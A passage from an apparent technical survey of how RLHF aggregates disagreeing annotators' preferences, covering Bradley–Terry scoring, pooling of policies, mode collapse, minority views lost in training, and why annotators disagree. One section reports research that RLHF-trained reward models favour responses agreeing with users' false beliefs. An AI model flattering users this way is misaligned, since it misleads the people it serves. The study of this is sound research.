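| Two equal camps: A, B, C and C, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Three equal camps: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Camps of 51% (A, B, C) and 49% (C, B, A) | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0.027, 0, −0.027 |
| The same camps, after a majority vote on each pair | 100% | 100% | 100% | A, B, C in order, with gaps that grow without limit |

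When annotators fall into three equal camps, two-thirds can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Each response then wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin, so the scores tie and the model predicts an even split on every pair, despite the two-thirds majority on each.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, but it does not always do so. In the two-camp example, B is everyone's second choice and gains nothing from it. B does gain if the set of responses includes D, a slightly clumsier paraphrase that everyone ranks just below B. B wins every comparison with D, so its average share of the vote rises to 67%, while A and C stay at 50%. The fitted model then predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, although the annotators are still evenly divided on that pair. B would come first even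 if A's camp had 60% of the annotators.

Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and others that Bradley–Terry scores are sensitive to near-duplicate responses. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues also report a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but the developer must still decide which responses count as similar.

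Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. With camps of 51 and 49 people, if just three members of the smaller camp falsely claim to prefer B to C, B's average share rises to 51.5%, ahead of A's 51%, and the smaller camp gets its second choice instead of its last. They would have to know roughly how everyone else was voting, which paid annotators normally don't.

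Taking a majority vote on each pair replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. This can be the better choice. In an example that Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed, 60% of people value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. But 90% prefer B to C, which gives B the highest Borda count, and the fitted model predicts that only 46% would choose A over B. Majority labels would rank A first, but they would also make the preference for it look unanimous.

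### Why comparisons do not reveal average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover how much each response benefits people on average from comparisons alone. Their proof uses two imaginary populations for whom response A is worth 0. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the others, for an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the others, for an average of −1. Half of each population chooses B, so the algorithm receives the same data from both, however many annotators there are, and must return the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

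A more realistic example is an assistant for college applicants, most of whose users come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Omitting it makes the answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the money, but a comparison records each preference as one click, regardless of its strength.

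Comparisons rank responses by average utility if the differences between annotators behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. That is plausible for lapses of attention but less so for opposing tastes, because some responses divide people much more than others. Regression on numerical ratings would recover average utility if people's ratings measured utility on a common scale.

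Asking each annotator more questions can also help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify which types of people make up the population, but one is not. How long someone takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is.

They also report a worst-case bound by Gölz and colleagues on the loss from this missing information. The bound assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness η. With a larger η, people more reliably choose the response with higher utility, even when the difference is small. For large η, the best response can have at least about η times the average utility of the one that reward learning selects, and this ratio could grow as fast as η². With one comparison per annotator, no method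 can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, so the choice of method can reduce the loss but not remove it.

### What trained reward models do with divided pairs

Real reward models compute every score from the same parameters, which allows errors that cannot occur under Borda count. Ge and colleagues proved, as Halpern and colleagues explain, that a model whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features can give the higher score to a response that every annotator likes less. This can happen because fitting minimises the total loss over all comparisons, so a change that improves many other predictions may reverse the model's ranking of a pair on which annotators agree unanimously.

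Lopsided votes also have a large effect because the score gap depends on the logarithm of the odds. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) compared responses that agree with a user's false belief with responses that correct it. When the Bradley–Terry model fits, the group with the higher average log-odds against the other gets the higher average reward, even if it wins fewer comparisons. Suppose one agreeing response beats each of nine corrections by 60% to 40%, but loses to a tenth, unusually clear correction by 99% to 1%. Its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the corrections get the higher average reward despite losing nine of the ten comparisons. When the model fits poorly, the average log-odds determine which group gets the higher average reward only if they exceed a margin that depends on the fitting error. In tests of public reward models, Shapira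 and colleagues found that agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a false belief.

*Diverging Preferences* tests whether reward models reproduce annotators' vote shares on pairs they were not trained on. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators chose different responses and at least one preference was more than slight, which was true of about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They trained some Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and others on all the votes, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they recorded the probability the model gave to the response it preferred.

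On MultiPref, training on all votes instead of majority labels lowered this probability from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The model trained on all votes was therefore less confident about both kinds of pair and distinguished them less clearly. Both models were about as decisive on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs with an agreed winner.

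A model trained by regression on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings had a similar problem. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, it scored the two responses 1.34 points apart. That is closer to the 1.57-point gap where annotators agreed on a winner than to the 0.86-point gap where they agreed on a tie.

This is consistent with the single-pair derivation, which applies to training pairs with enough votes. For a new pair, the model has to predict disagreement from the text alone. It can represent that prediction only by giving the two responses similar scores, even when one is long and detailed and the other is short.

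*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found a similarly weak signal in a simpler task, detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on vote shares ranked contested comments slightly above unanimous ones. They scored 0.01 to 0.08 higher than a baseline that used only word frequencies, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that identifying disagreement may need a dedicated predictor. For this reason, some researchers have built reward models that predict a spread of scores.

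### Acceptable answers that a single winner leaves out

Comparisons force annotators to name a winner even if they would be happy with either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Its final dataset covers 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

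On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that also had majority support. Choosing winners also exaggerated the differences between positions. Responses in positions A, B and C won on 57, 36 and 14 prompts respectively, but had majority support on 79, 80 and 73. The top responses were tied on 44 prompts, so many of the wins depended on how the researchers broke ties.

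Chua and colleagues suggest that the discarded responses often reflect a different but legitimate point of view. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. The 79% figure is weak evidence for this explanation. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support.

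The written reasons are better evidence that the judgments were thoughtful. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three judges accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and the language of business. But the examples are only illustrations, and with three judges per prompt, a "majority" can mean two people.

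Chua and colleagues also trained no reward model, and a Bradley–Terry model would give the runner-up a score instead of discarding it. Acceptability also differs from preference, since someone can accept two responses and still clearly prefer one. The study does show that forced comparisons can hide agreement as well as disagreement. If all three judges accept both responses but two slightly prefer A, a majority label records only that A is better.

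### How the labels change the trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of handling the same disagreements in different ways. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs had about three raters, who gave different scores in about 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much the toxicity of the models' outputs fell.

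| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's score | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. But part of the difference may come from the amount of data. The full set has 5,475 toxicity ratings, while the set that keeps only the first rater's judgment has at most one for each of the 1,761 pairs. Only about 15% of pairs were unanimous, which would leave roughly 260 for the version that keeps only those pairs. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about consensus itself.

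The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both give at most one label per pair. Averaging did much better than majority voting, and almost as well as keeping every rating. One possible reason is that an average still reflects a minority's strong objection. If two people rate a response 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority label is 1, while the rounded average is 2. With about three raters and five options, many pairs may also have had no majority.

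Toxicity is a narrow test, because a model may produce fewer toxic responses by adopting the stricter raters' standard instead of preserving disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

The choice of raters also affected toxicity scores, which were 0.035 lower in models trained on women's ratings than in models trained on men's. This difference was smaller than the one between averaging and majority voting. Raters within each group disagreed considerably, so training a separate model for each group would still combine conflicting judgments.

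The rating scale also matters. Ali and colleagues found that toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with binary ones, though the binary version excluded neutral ratings and so had less data. A binary scale can also hide how strongly people disagree. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues, a policy on abortion and one on traffic might each have 60% approval, but on a finer scale, opinions about abortion could cluster at the extremes while opinions about traffic stay near the middle. RLHF developers often collect graded judgments, then reduce them to "A", "B" or "tie" before training.

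To measure this loss, Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 Thai crowdworkers to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 people to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards a typical distribution. The other trained a neural network on the individual answers, so it could learn, for instance, that one person was usually harsher than others. The network had almost no advantage with binary answers, but it matched averaging with 44% fewer people when answers were on a five-point scale and 54% fewer when they were on an 11-point scale.

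When they replaced the measure of error with losses like those in RLHF, the saving on five-point answers was 29%. Training the network also requires answers from extra people, which reduces the saving to about 20% in their worked example of 10,000 items. They did not train a reward model, and every participant answered every question, which is unusual in preference datasets. A developer who wanted to use the method with a larger, changing group of annotators would need to record who gave each answer and adapt the network to handle missing answers.

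## How optimising an averaged reward can favour a response few people want

Once developers have a reward, the penalised objective determines which policy is best. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Fan finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative must be the same for every response:

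$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \lambda$$

Solving for the policy and rescaling gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this policy is its only maximum. In effect, training multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. The formula gives the result of perfect optimisation.

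*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language-model researchers largely rediscovered. The formula also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence, which is why an earlier paper is titled *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

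### Averaging two groups' rewards

Suppose developers fit one reward, $r_1$, to one group of annotators and another, $r_2$, to a second group. Training on each reward separately would produce the policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Training on the average of the two rewards produces

$$\pi_{\mathrm{avg}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/2\beta} \;=\; \sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_1/\beta}}\,\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_2/\beta}} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\pi_1\,\pi_2}$$

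This is the geometric pool of the two policies, meaning their geometric mean rescaled to sum to one. If the average is weighted, the weights become exponents.

Some methods use this result directly. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model per objective. They then chose each next word by raising each model's probabilities to a weight set by the user and multiplying the results, so changing the weights required no retraining. With three equally weighted objectives for an assistant, this method achieved 12.8% more reward overall than merging the models' parameters. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) applies a similar closed form to diffusion models.

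If developers add the rewards instead of averaging them, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_1\pi_2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. When the reference model is uniform, this policy is the rescaled product of the two policies, which is the result Dempster's rule gives for ordinary probabilities.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the penalty weight β by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding two rewards is therefore the same as averaging them and halving β, so a developer who averages rewards can arrive at Dempster's rule just by weakening the penalty.

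### Zadeh's numbers as policies

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the firm email, the conciliatory email or response C, which changes the subject. A policy trained only for the first group would write the firm email with probability 0.99 − ε, C with probability 0.01 and the conciliatory email with a tiny probability ε. A policy trained only for the second group would swap the probabilities of the two emails. The table gives the probability of C when developers combine the groups.

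| ε | Averaged reward | Summed reward | Average of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 83% | 98% | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 61% | 83% | 1% |
| 0.000101 | 33% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |

Before rescaling, the geometric pool gives C a weight of 0.01 and each email a weight of about $\sqrt{0.99\,\varepsilon}$. The three responses tie when $0.99\,\varepsilon = 0.0001$, or when ε is about 0.000101. Below that value, C has the largest weight, although each group's policy would produce it only 1% of the time.

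The averaged rewards tie when each group scores C exactly halfway between its favourite email and the one it dislikes. A ratio of 0.99 to 0.01 corresponds to a score gap of 4.6β, so each group scores its favourite 4.6β above C, and the tie occurs if it also scores C 4.6β above the other email. At ε = 0.000001 the second gap is 9.2β, so each group scores C much closer to its favourite than to the email it dislikes, and C has the highest average.

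These gaps can come from mild preferences. If β is 0.1, the gaps are 0.46 and 0.92. Under the Bradley–Terry model, members of the first group would choose the firm email over C 61% of the time, and C over the conciliatory email 72% of the time.

This can also happen when developers fit a single reward model to all the groups' choices. If the groups are equally large, C beats each email by about 55% to 45%. The fitted model scores C about 0.21 above both emails, and the best policy at β = 0.1 produces C about 80% of the time. If the same annotators picked one of the three responses, with probabilities that followed the same scores, only about a third would choose C.

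### Pooling the policies instead

The last column of the table uses linear pooling, which averages the policies themselves. It gives each email 49.5% and C 1% whatever the value of ε. A developer could do this by training both policies and choosing one at random for each request.

The geometric pool avoids anything that either group's policy almost never writes. A lemma in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) helps explain why. It implies that the geometric pool has the lowest possible average divergence from the policies it combines, and this divergence is very large for a policy that often writes something one of them almost never writes. At ε = 0.000001, the average divergence is 4.4 for the geometric pool and 6.1 for the linear one. The paper also proves that if developers penalise the average divergence from several reference models, the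 geometric pool of those models replaces the single reference model in the formula for the best policy.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, place both kinds of pooling in one family. They combine the rewards of $N$ people with

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r)(y) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i(y)}\right)$$

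and they combine people's probabilities with

$$P_\alpha(y) \;\propto\; \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(y)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At α = 0, the first formula becomes the average reward. The second becomes the geometric pool at α = 0 and the linear pool at α = 1. They prove that the two formulas give the same result for every α if each person's probabilities follow the Plackett–Luce model. This model extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several responses and makes $P_i(y)$ proportional to $e^{r_i(y)}$.

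The proof writes each reward as $r_i(y) = \log P_i(y) + \log Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the person's normalising constant. Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$e^{\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r)(y)} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i^{\alpha}\,P_i(y)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If the constants $Z_i$ are all equal, they factor out and disappear when the result is rescaled. Park and colleagues justify treating them as equal by assuming a common bound on everyone's rewards, but people can share a bound and still have different constants. The constants are guaranteed to cancel only at α = 0, because there they multiply every response by the same amount.

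This matters in practice because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. At α = 1, adding 2.2 to all of the first group's scores multiplies that group's weight by nine. An even split between the emails then becomes 89% for the firm one and 10% for the conciliatory one. The theorem is therefore exact for averaged rewards, but for other values of α developers must first give everyone's rewards the same normalising constant.

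With equal constants, the family gives C the following probabilities.

| α | What the rule combines | ε = 0.000001 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | The lowest probability from either group | 99.98% | 83% |
| −1 | The harmonic mean | 99.96% | 71% |
| 0 | The geometric mean | 83% | 14% |
| 1 | The arithmetic mean | 1% | 1% |
| ∞ | The highest probability from either group | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The first row corresponds to judging each response by the group that likes it least, as max–min objectives do. The second row corresponds to a proposed safeguard against reward-model errors. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recommend replacing an uncertain reward with $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, which lowers the score of any response on which several reward models disagree. This caution is sensible if the models disagree because they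 make different mistakes. But if they disagree because they represent different people, it penalises both camps' favourite responses and makes C even more likely.

Geometric pooling also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the true value of ε is 0.001, so each email gets 43% and C gets 14%. If only the first group exaggerates its dislike by reporting 0.000001, the firm email rises to 74%. If both groups do this, C gets 83%, and by their true scores both are worse off than if they had been honest. Park and colleagues give a more extreme example for α = −∞, where one annotator can misreport and move the result exactly to her own opinion, however many others disagree. They propose charging annotators for the effect of their reports on everyone else, but acknowledge that most existing RLHF systems do not do this.

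### Fair compromise or mistake

C can be a fair compromise if the two groups' rewards measure how much people gain, on a common scale. At ε = 0.000001, each group loses 4.6β if it gets C instead of its favourite email. If one group's favourite is sent, the other group loses 13.8β, so the average loss is 6.9β, and picking one of the two favourites at random gives the same average. C is therefore the best choice for the two groups together. At ε = 0.001, the average loss from sending either favourite is only 3.4β, while C still loses each group 4.6β. C is then the worst choice, and optimising the averaged reward gives it a probability of only 14%.

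However, a reward learned from comparisons does not measure gains in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone cannot reveal average utility, so a developer who defends C as a compromise needs other evidence of how strongly people feel.

If the rewards express beliefs about a fact, the same result is usually a mistake. For example, the three responses might give different dates for a treaty. Each group is almost certain of a different date, gives the other group's date a one-in-a-million chance, and gives the third date a 1% chance. A policy trained on the average reward would state the third date 83% of the time. That could be justified only if both groups had independent evidence strong enough to support their one-in-a-million figures, which is the same condition that makes Dempster's rule correct for Zadeh's doctors. Linear pooling avoids this error but still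 gives a wrong date at least half the time. A better answer would tell the user that the sources conflict.

A response can also suit few people when it follows the majority on every attribute instead of compromising between preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that averaging can fail the same user on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. Suppose 60% of people hold the majority preference on each of these, independently of the others. A policy that follows all three majorities then matches all the preferences of only 22% of people, while 6% are in the minority on all three.

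Changing the weight of each quality in the reward does not solve this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that as the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on the best response for the chosen weights. Users whose own weights favour a different response are then worse off than if the system had used those weights.

### Small majorities and ties

With only two responses, there is no compromise for the policy to favour, but it can still greatly exaggerate a majority. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that if a share $p$ of people prefer a response, its probability under the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and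 100. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a response that 80% of people prefer gets a probability of 99.9999%.

The table shows how often the best policy writes the firm email.

| People who prefer the firm email | Reference model writes it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
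| 51% | 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 51% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 87% | Almost 100% |

When people split evenly, the responses' scores tie, and the reference model determines their relative probabilities. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that training leaves these relative probabilities unchanged at any penalty strength. If the model already wrote the conciliatory email nine times in ten, it will still do so after training, even though half the annotators objected every time. The same happens with the two equal camps that rank three responses in opposite orders, because all three scores tie. Someone who looked only at the trained policy might conclude that people had favoured the conciliatory email, when its frequency came from earlier training.

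When the majority is slight, the strength of the penalty decides which response the policy favours. In the fourth row, the firm email has 51% support and a score lead of 0.04. It needs a lead of more than 2.2β to overcome the reference model, so it loses at β = 0.1 and wins easily at β = 0.01. Neither policy produces the two responses in close to a 51–49 split. GX-Chen and colleagues also describe β = 0.001 as common, and at that setting a score lead of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal responses more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

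Researchers disagree about what causes this concentration. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the divergence penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports the second explanation, since weakening the penalty increases the concentration. Without any penalty, the policy always produces the highest-scoring response, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse", following Xiao and colleagues.

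But Slocum and colleagues are right that a single number, β, controls both how closely the policy follows the reference model and how varied its responses are. They propose setting these separately. With an even reference model, their method can then reproduce the population's split exactly. They got the best results between this and the standard objective. They suggest that exaggerating majorities somewhat is useful when disagreement is mostly noise, as it may be in their dataset, where raters disagreed 37% of the time.

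GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. For responses that score above a chosen threshold, they adjust the reward to offset differences in how likely the reference model is to produce each one, so that the best policy produces them all equally often. This would give tied camps equal shares, but it would not help them in the Zadeh case if C were the only response above the threshold.

### Minority views lost in training

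In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured how training a model towards one side of a disagreement affects its ability to express the other. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, using supervised fine-tuning on all three, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They then tested the models on new questions, including some about work and family, subjects they had left out of training.

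The trained side came to dominate under all three methods. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose it on nearly all the new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when asked for it, and in RLHF and DPO this decline was larger when the penalty was weaker. The same effects appeared when the models answered in their own words, though in that case their ability to argue for the other side on request declined later.

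In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models that had almost completely lost this ability and trained them briefly to match answers to views. Both recognition and the ability to follow requests rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Similar wording in the prompts for the two tasks may explain part of the recovery.

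These experiments deliberately used a one-sided training signal, so they show what can happen once the reward favours one side, but they do not test whether a response like C would emerge from two opposed rewards. In some RLHF runs, the researchers reversed 25% or 45% of the preference labels, but they chose the questions at random, which resembles careless annotation more than it resembles two groups that disagree consistently.

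Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop one side from dominating the model's default answers. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises departures from that mix. They prove that the best policy then differs from the ordinary RLHF policy only in how often each perspective appears, while the relative probabilities of responses within a perspective stay the same. The resulting frequencies are a geometric pool of the target mix and the RLHF mix. If RLHF alone would give a minority view 1% and the target is 50%, pooling the two with equal weight gives it about 9%.

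In this case geometric pooling helps the minority, because the target gives its view substantial weight. As long as the developer keeps the new penalty's strength fixed, a perspective in the target never disappears entirely, however weak the usual penalty becomes. In two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method increased the reward on one cultural value while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method also preserves the model's ability to express a view on request.

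## When human preferences can be treated as evidence

A combination rule receives the same numbers whether annotators disagree about the date of a treaty or about how firm an email should be, so the developer has to check beforehand whether the judgments meet the rule's assumptions. The rules from the theory of evidence make up to five:

- exactly one answer in the frame is true
- the frame includes every possible answer
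- the sources are independent
- the analyst knows how reliable each source is
- the sources are sincere

Martin says Dempster's rule requires sources to be independent and reliable. Averaging also works for dependent sources, but he warns that it still requires every source to be totally reliable. Engineers rarely need to state this reliability assumption because a thermometer, unlike an annotator, cannot benefit from a false reading.

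### Whether there is one true answer

Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers may want annotators to play. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment, by answering as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority to decide how the model should behave, because they are a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares annotators in this third role to a "mini-legislature".

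A question has one true answer if it is about a fact or about what the designers would say. If it is about a community's preferences, the true answer is a proportion, such as 60% preferring one response, and neither response is itself true or false. If the annotators have the authority to decide the question, their decision creates the answer, so there is no existing answer for their judgments to be evidence of.

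Suppose six of ten annotators choose response A and four choose B. The appropriate result depends on their role:

| What the annotators are doing | 6 against 4 | 60 against 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for the designers | The designers' own answer, or A as a stand-in | The same |
| Giving evidence about a fact, each with a 60% chance of being right | A is right with probability 0.69 | A is right with probability 0.9997 |
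| Showing what their community prefers | About 60% prefer A (95% interval: 31% to 83%) | About 60% prefer A (50% to 69%) |
| Deciding | Depends on the voting rule | Depends on the voting rule |

The factual row assumes that the annotators are independent, that each is right with probability $p$, and that A and B were equally likely at the start. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{A is right})}{P(\text{B is right})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{6-4}$$

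With $p = 0.6$ the odds are 2.25 to 1. Accumulating support is correct here, and so is the near certainty that a larger group produces. If each member of a panel of 101 has a 60% chance of being right about a fact, the panel's majority is right 98% of the time. If 60% is instead the share of people who hold a preference, a panel that returns the majority's answer 98% of the time exaggerates that preference. Coyne uses this kind of reasoning, which goes back to Condorcet, to defend passing on only the majority's answer for factual questions.

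However, the assumed reliability has to be consistent with the observed split. If each annotator were right 90% of the time, the formula would give A odds of 81 to 1. But ten such annotators would split 6–4 in either direction only about 1% of the time, so the split would be a good reason to doubt the 90% figure.

If the developer wants to know what a community prefers, a 6–4 split among ten annotators is the answer. Adding annotators should narrow the interval around 60%, and a rule that moves the result towards 100% is wrong. But if the annotators are standing in for the designers, the designers can treat the split as noise and overrule all ten.

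Where annotators have authority, the voting rule needs a justification. Coyne describes majority rule as the default, and notes that people often think the losers have reason to accept it, particularly if they vote on many issues and can expect to win some. This defence is much weaker if the same four annotators lose every time. A developer could instead have the model produce A six times in ten, or look for a response that both sides accept. These options also need a moral argument, because the vote count alone does not favour any of them.

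Annotators' role also affects how developers should recruit and question them. Experts suit factual questions, while a random or representative sample suits questions the public should decide. Among Coyne's sample questions, "Which best fits company policy?" asks annotators to stand in for the designers, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about a community. Developers can use agreement between annotators to check quality when there is a single standard to find, but this works poorly for a representative sample, whose members have no reason to agree.

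### Why annotators disagree

Research on why annotators disagree gives some idea of how often their judgments have a correct answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal if the task made annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes among the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

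For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They marked each one as "orthogonal" if both answers were correct at once, as subjective if the other answer rested on a different but valid reading, or as an error. Their original answers matched on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. With errors corrected and orthogonal answers counted as agreement, the agreement rate was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. The error rate ranged from 2% to 21%, but the true rate could be higher because people may be slow to call their own answers mistakes.

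*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tests this less directly, without relying on such admissions. Annotators had labelled posts as hateful or offensive and highlighted the words that justified the label. If misreading caused the disagreements, pairs of annotators who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. But 73.1% of these pairs had an overlap of at least 0.3, where overlap is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. Their average overlap was 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 for annotators who chose the same label. They had noticed the same words but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places. That makes misreading an unlikely cause, though the instructions may still have left the line unclear.

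In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated 9,738 model responses for cultural appropriateness and explained their ratings. Each response had three raters. The researchers then read the explanations for the 50 responses with the widest spread of ratings, all of which had received both a 1 and a 5. In almost all cases, the raters at both extremes gave coherent reasons but applied different standards.

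For example, a model refused to write a post about the harms of the hijab. Two raters gave the refusal a 5 for respecting Islamic values, and the third gave it a 1 for not doing the task. Another response implied that a man may marry at most two women. Two raters gave it a 1 because the Qur'an permits up to four, while the third gave it a 5 without mentioning the mistake. An expert could settle the disagreement about marriage, but not the one about the hijab or a third over an answer to "Does God create evil?", where both sides gave informed theological arguments.

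*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found little agreement among seven annotators who compared stories. They had not rushed, since their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. But some cared more about a clear narrative, and others about emotional immediacy. Seven people are too few to show how common each taste is.

*Diverging Preferences* provides the best evidence about preference data itself. It groups the causes of disagreement into ten categories, developed from 100 divided comparisons in each of two datasets. Three of its researchers then classified 50 new comparisons from each dataset, with moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

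| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
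| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

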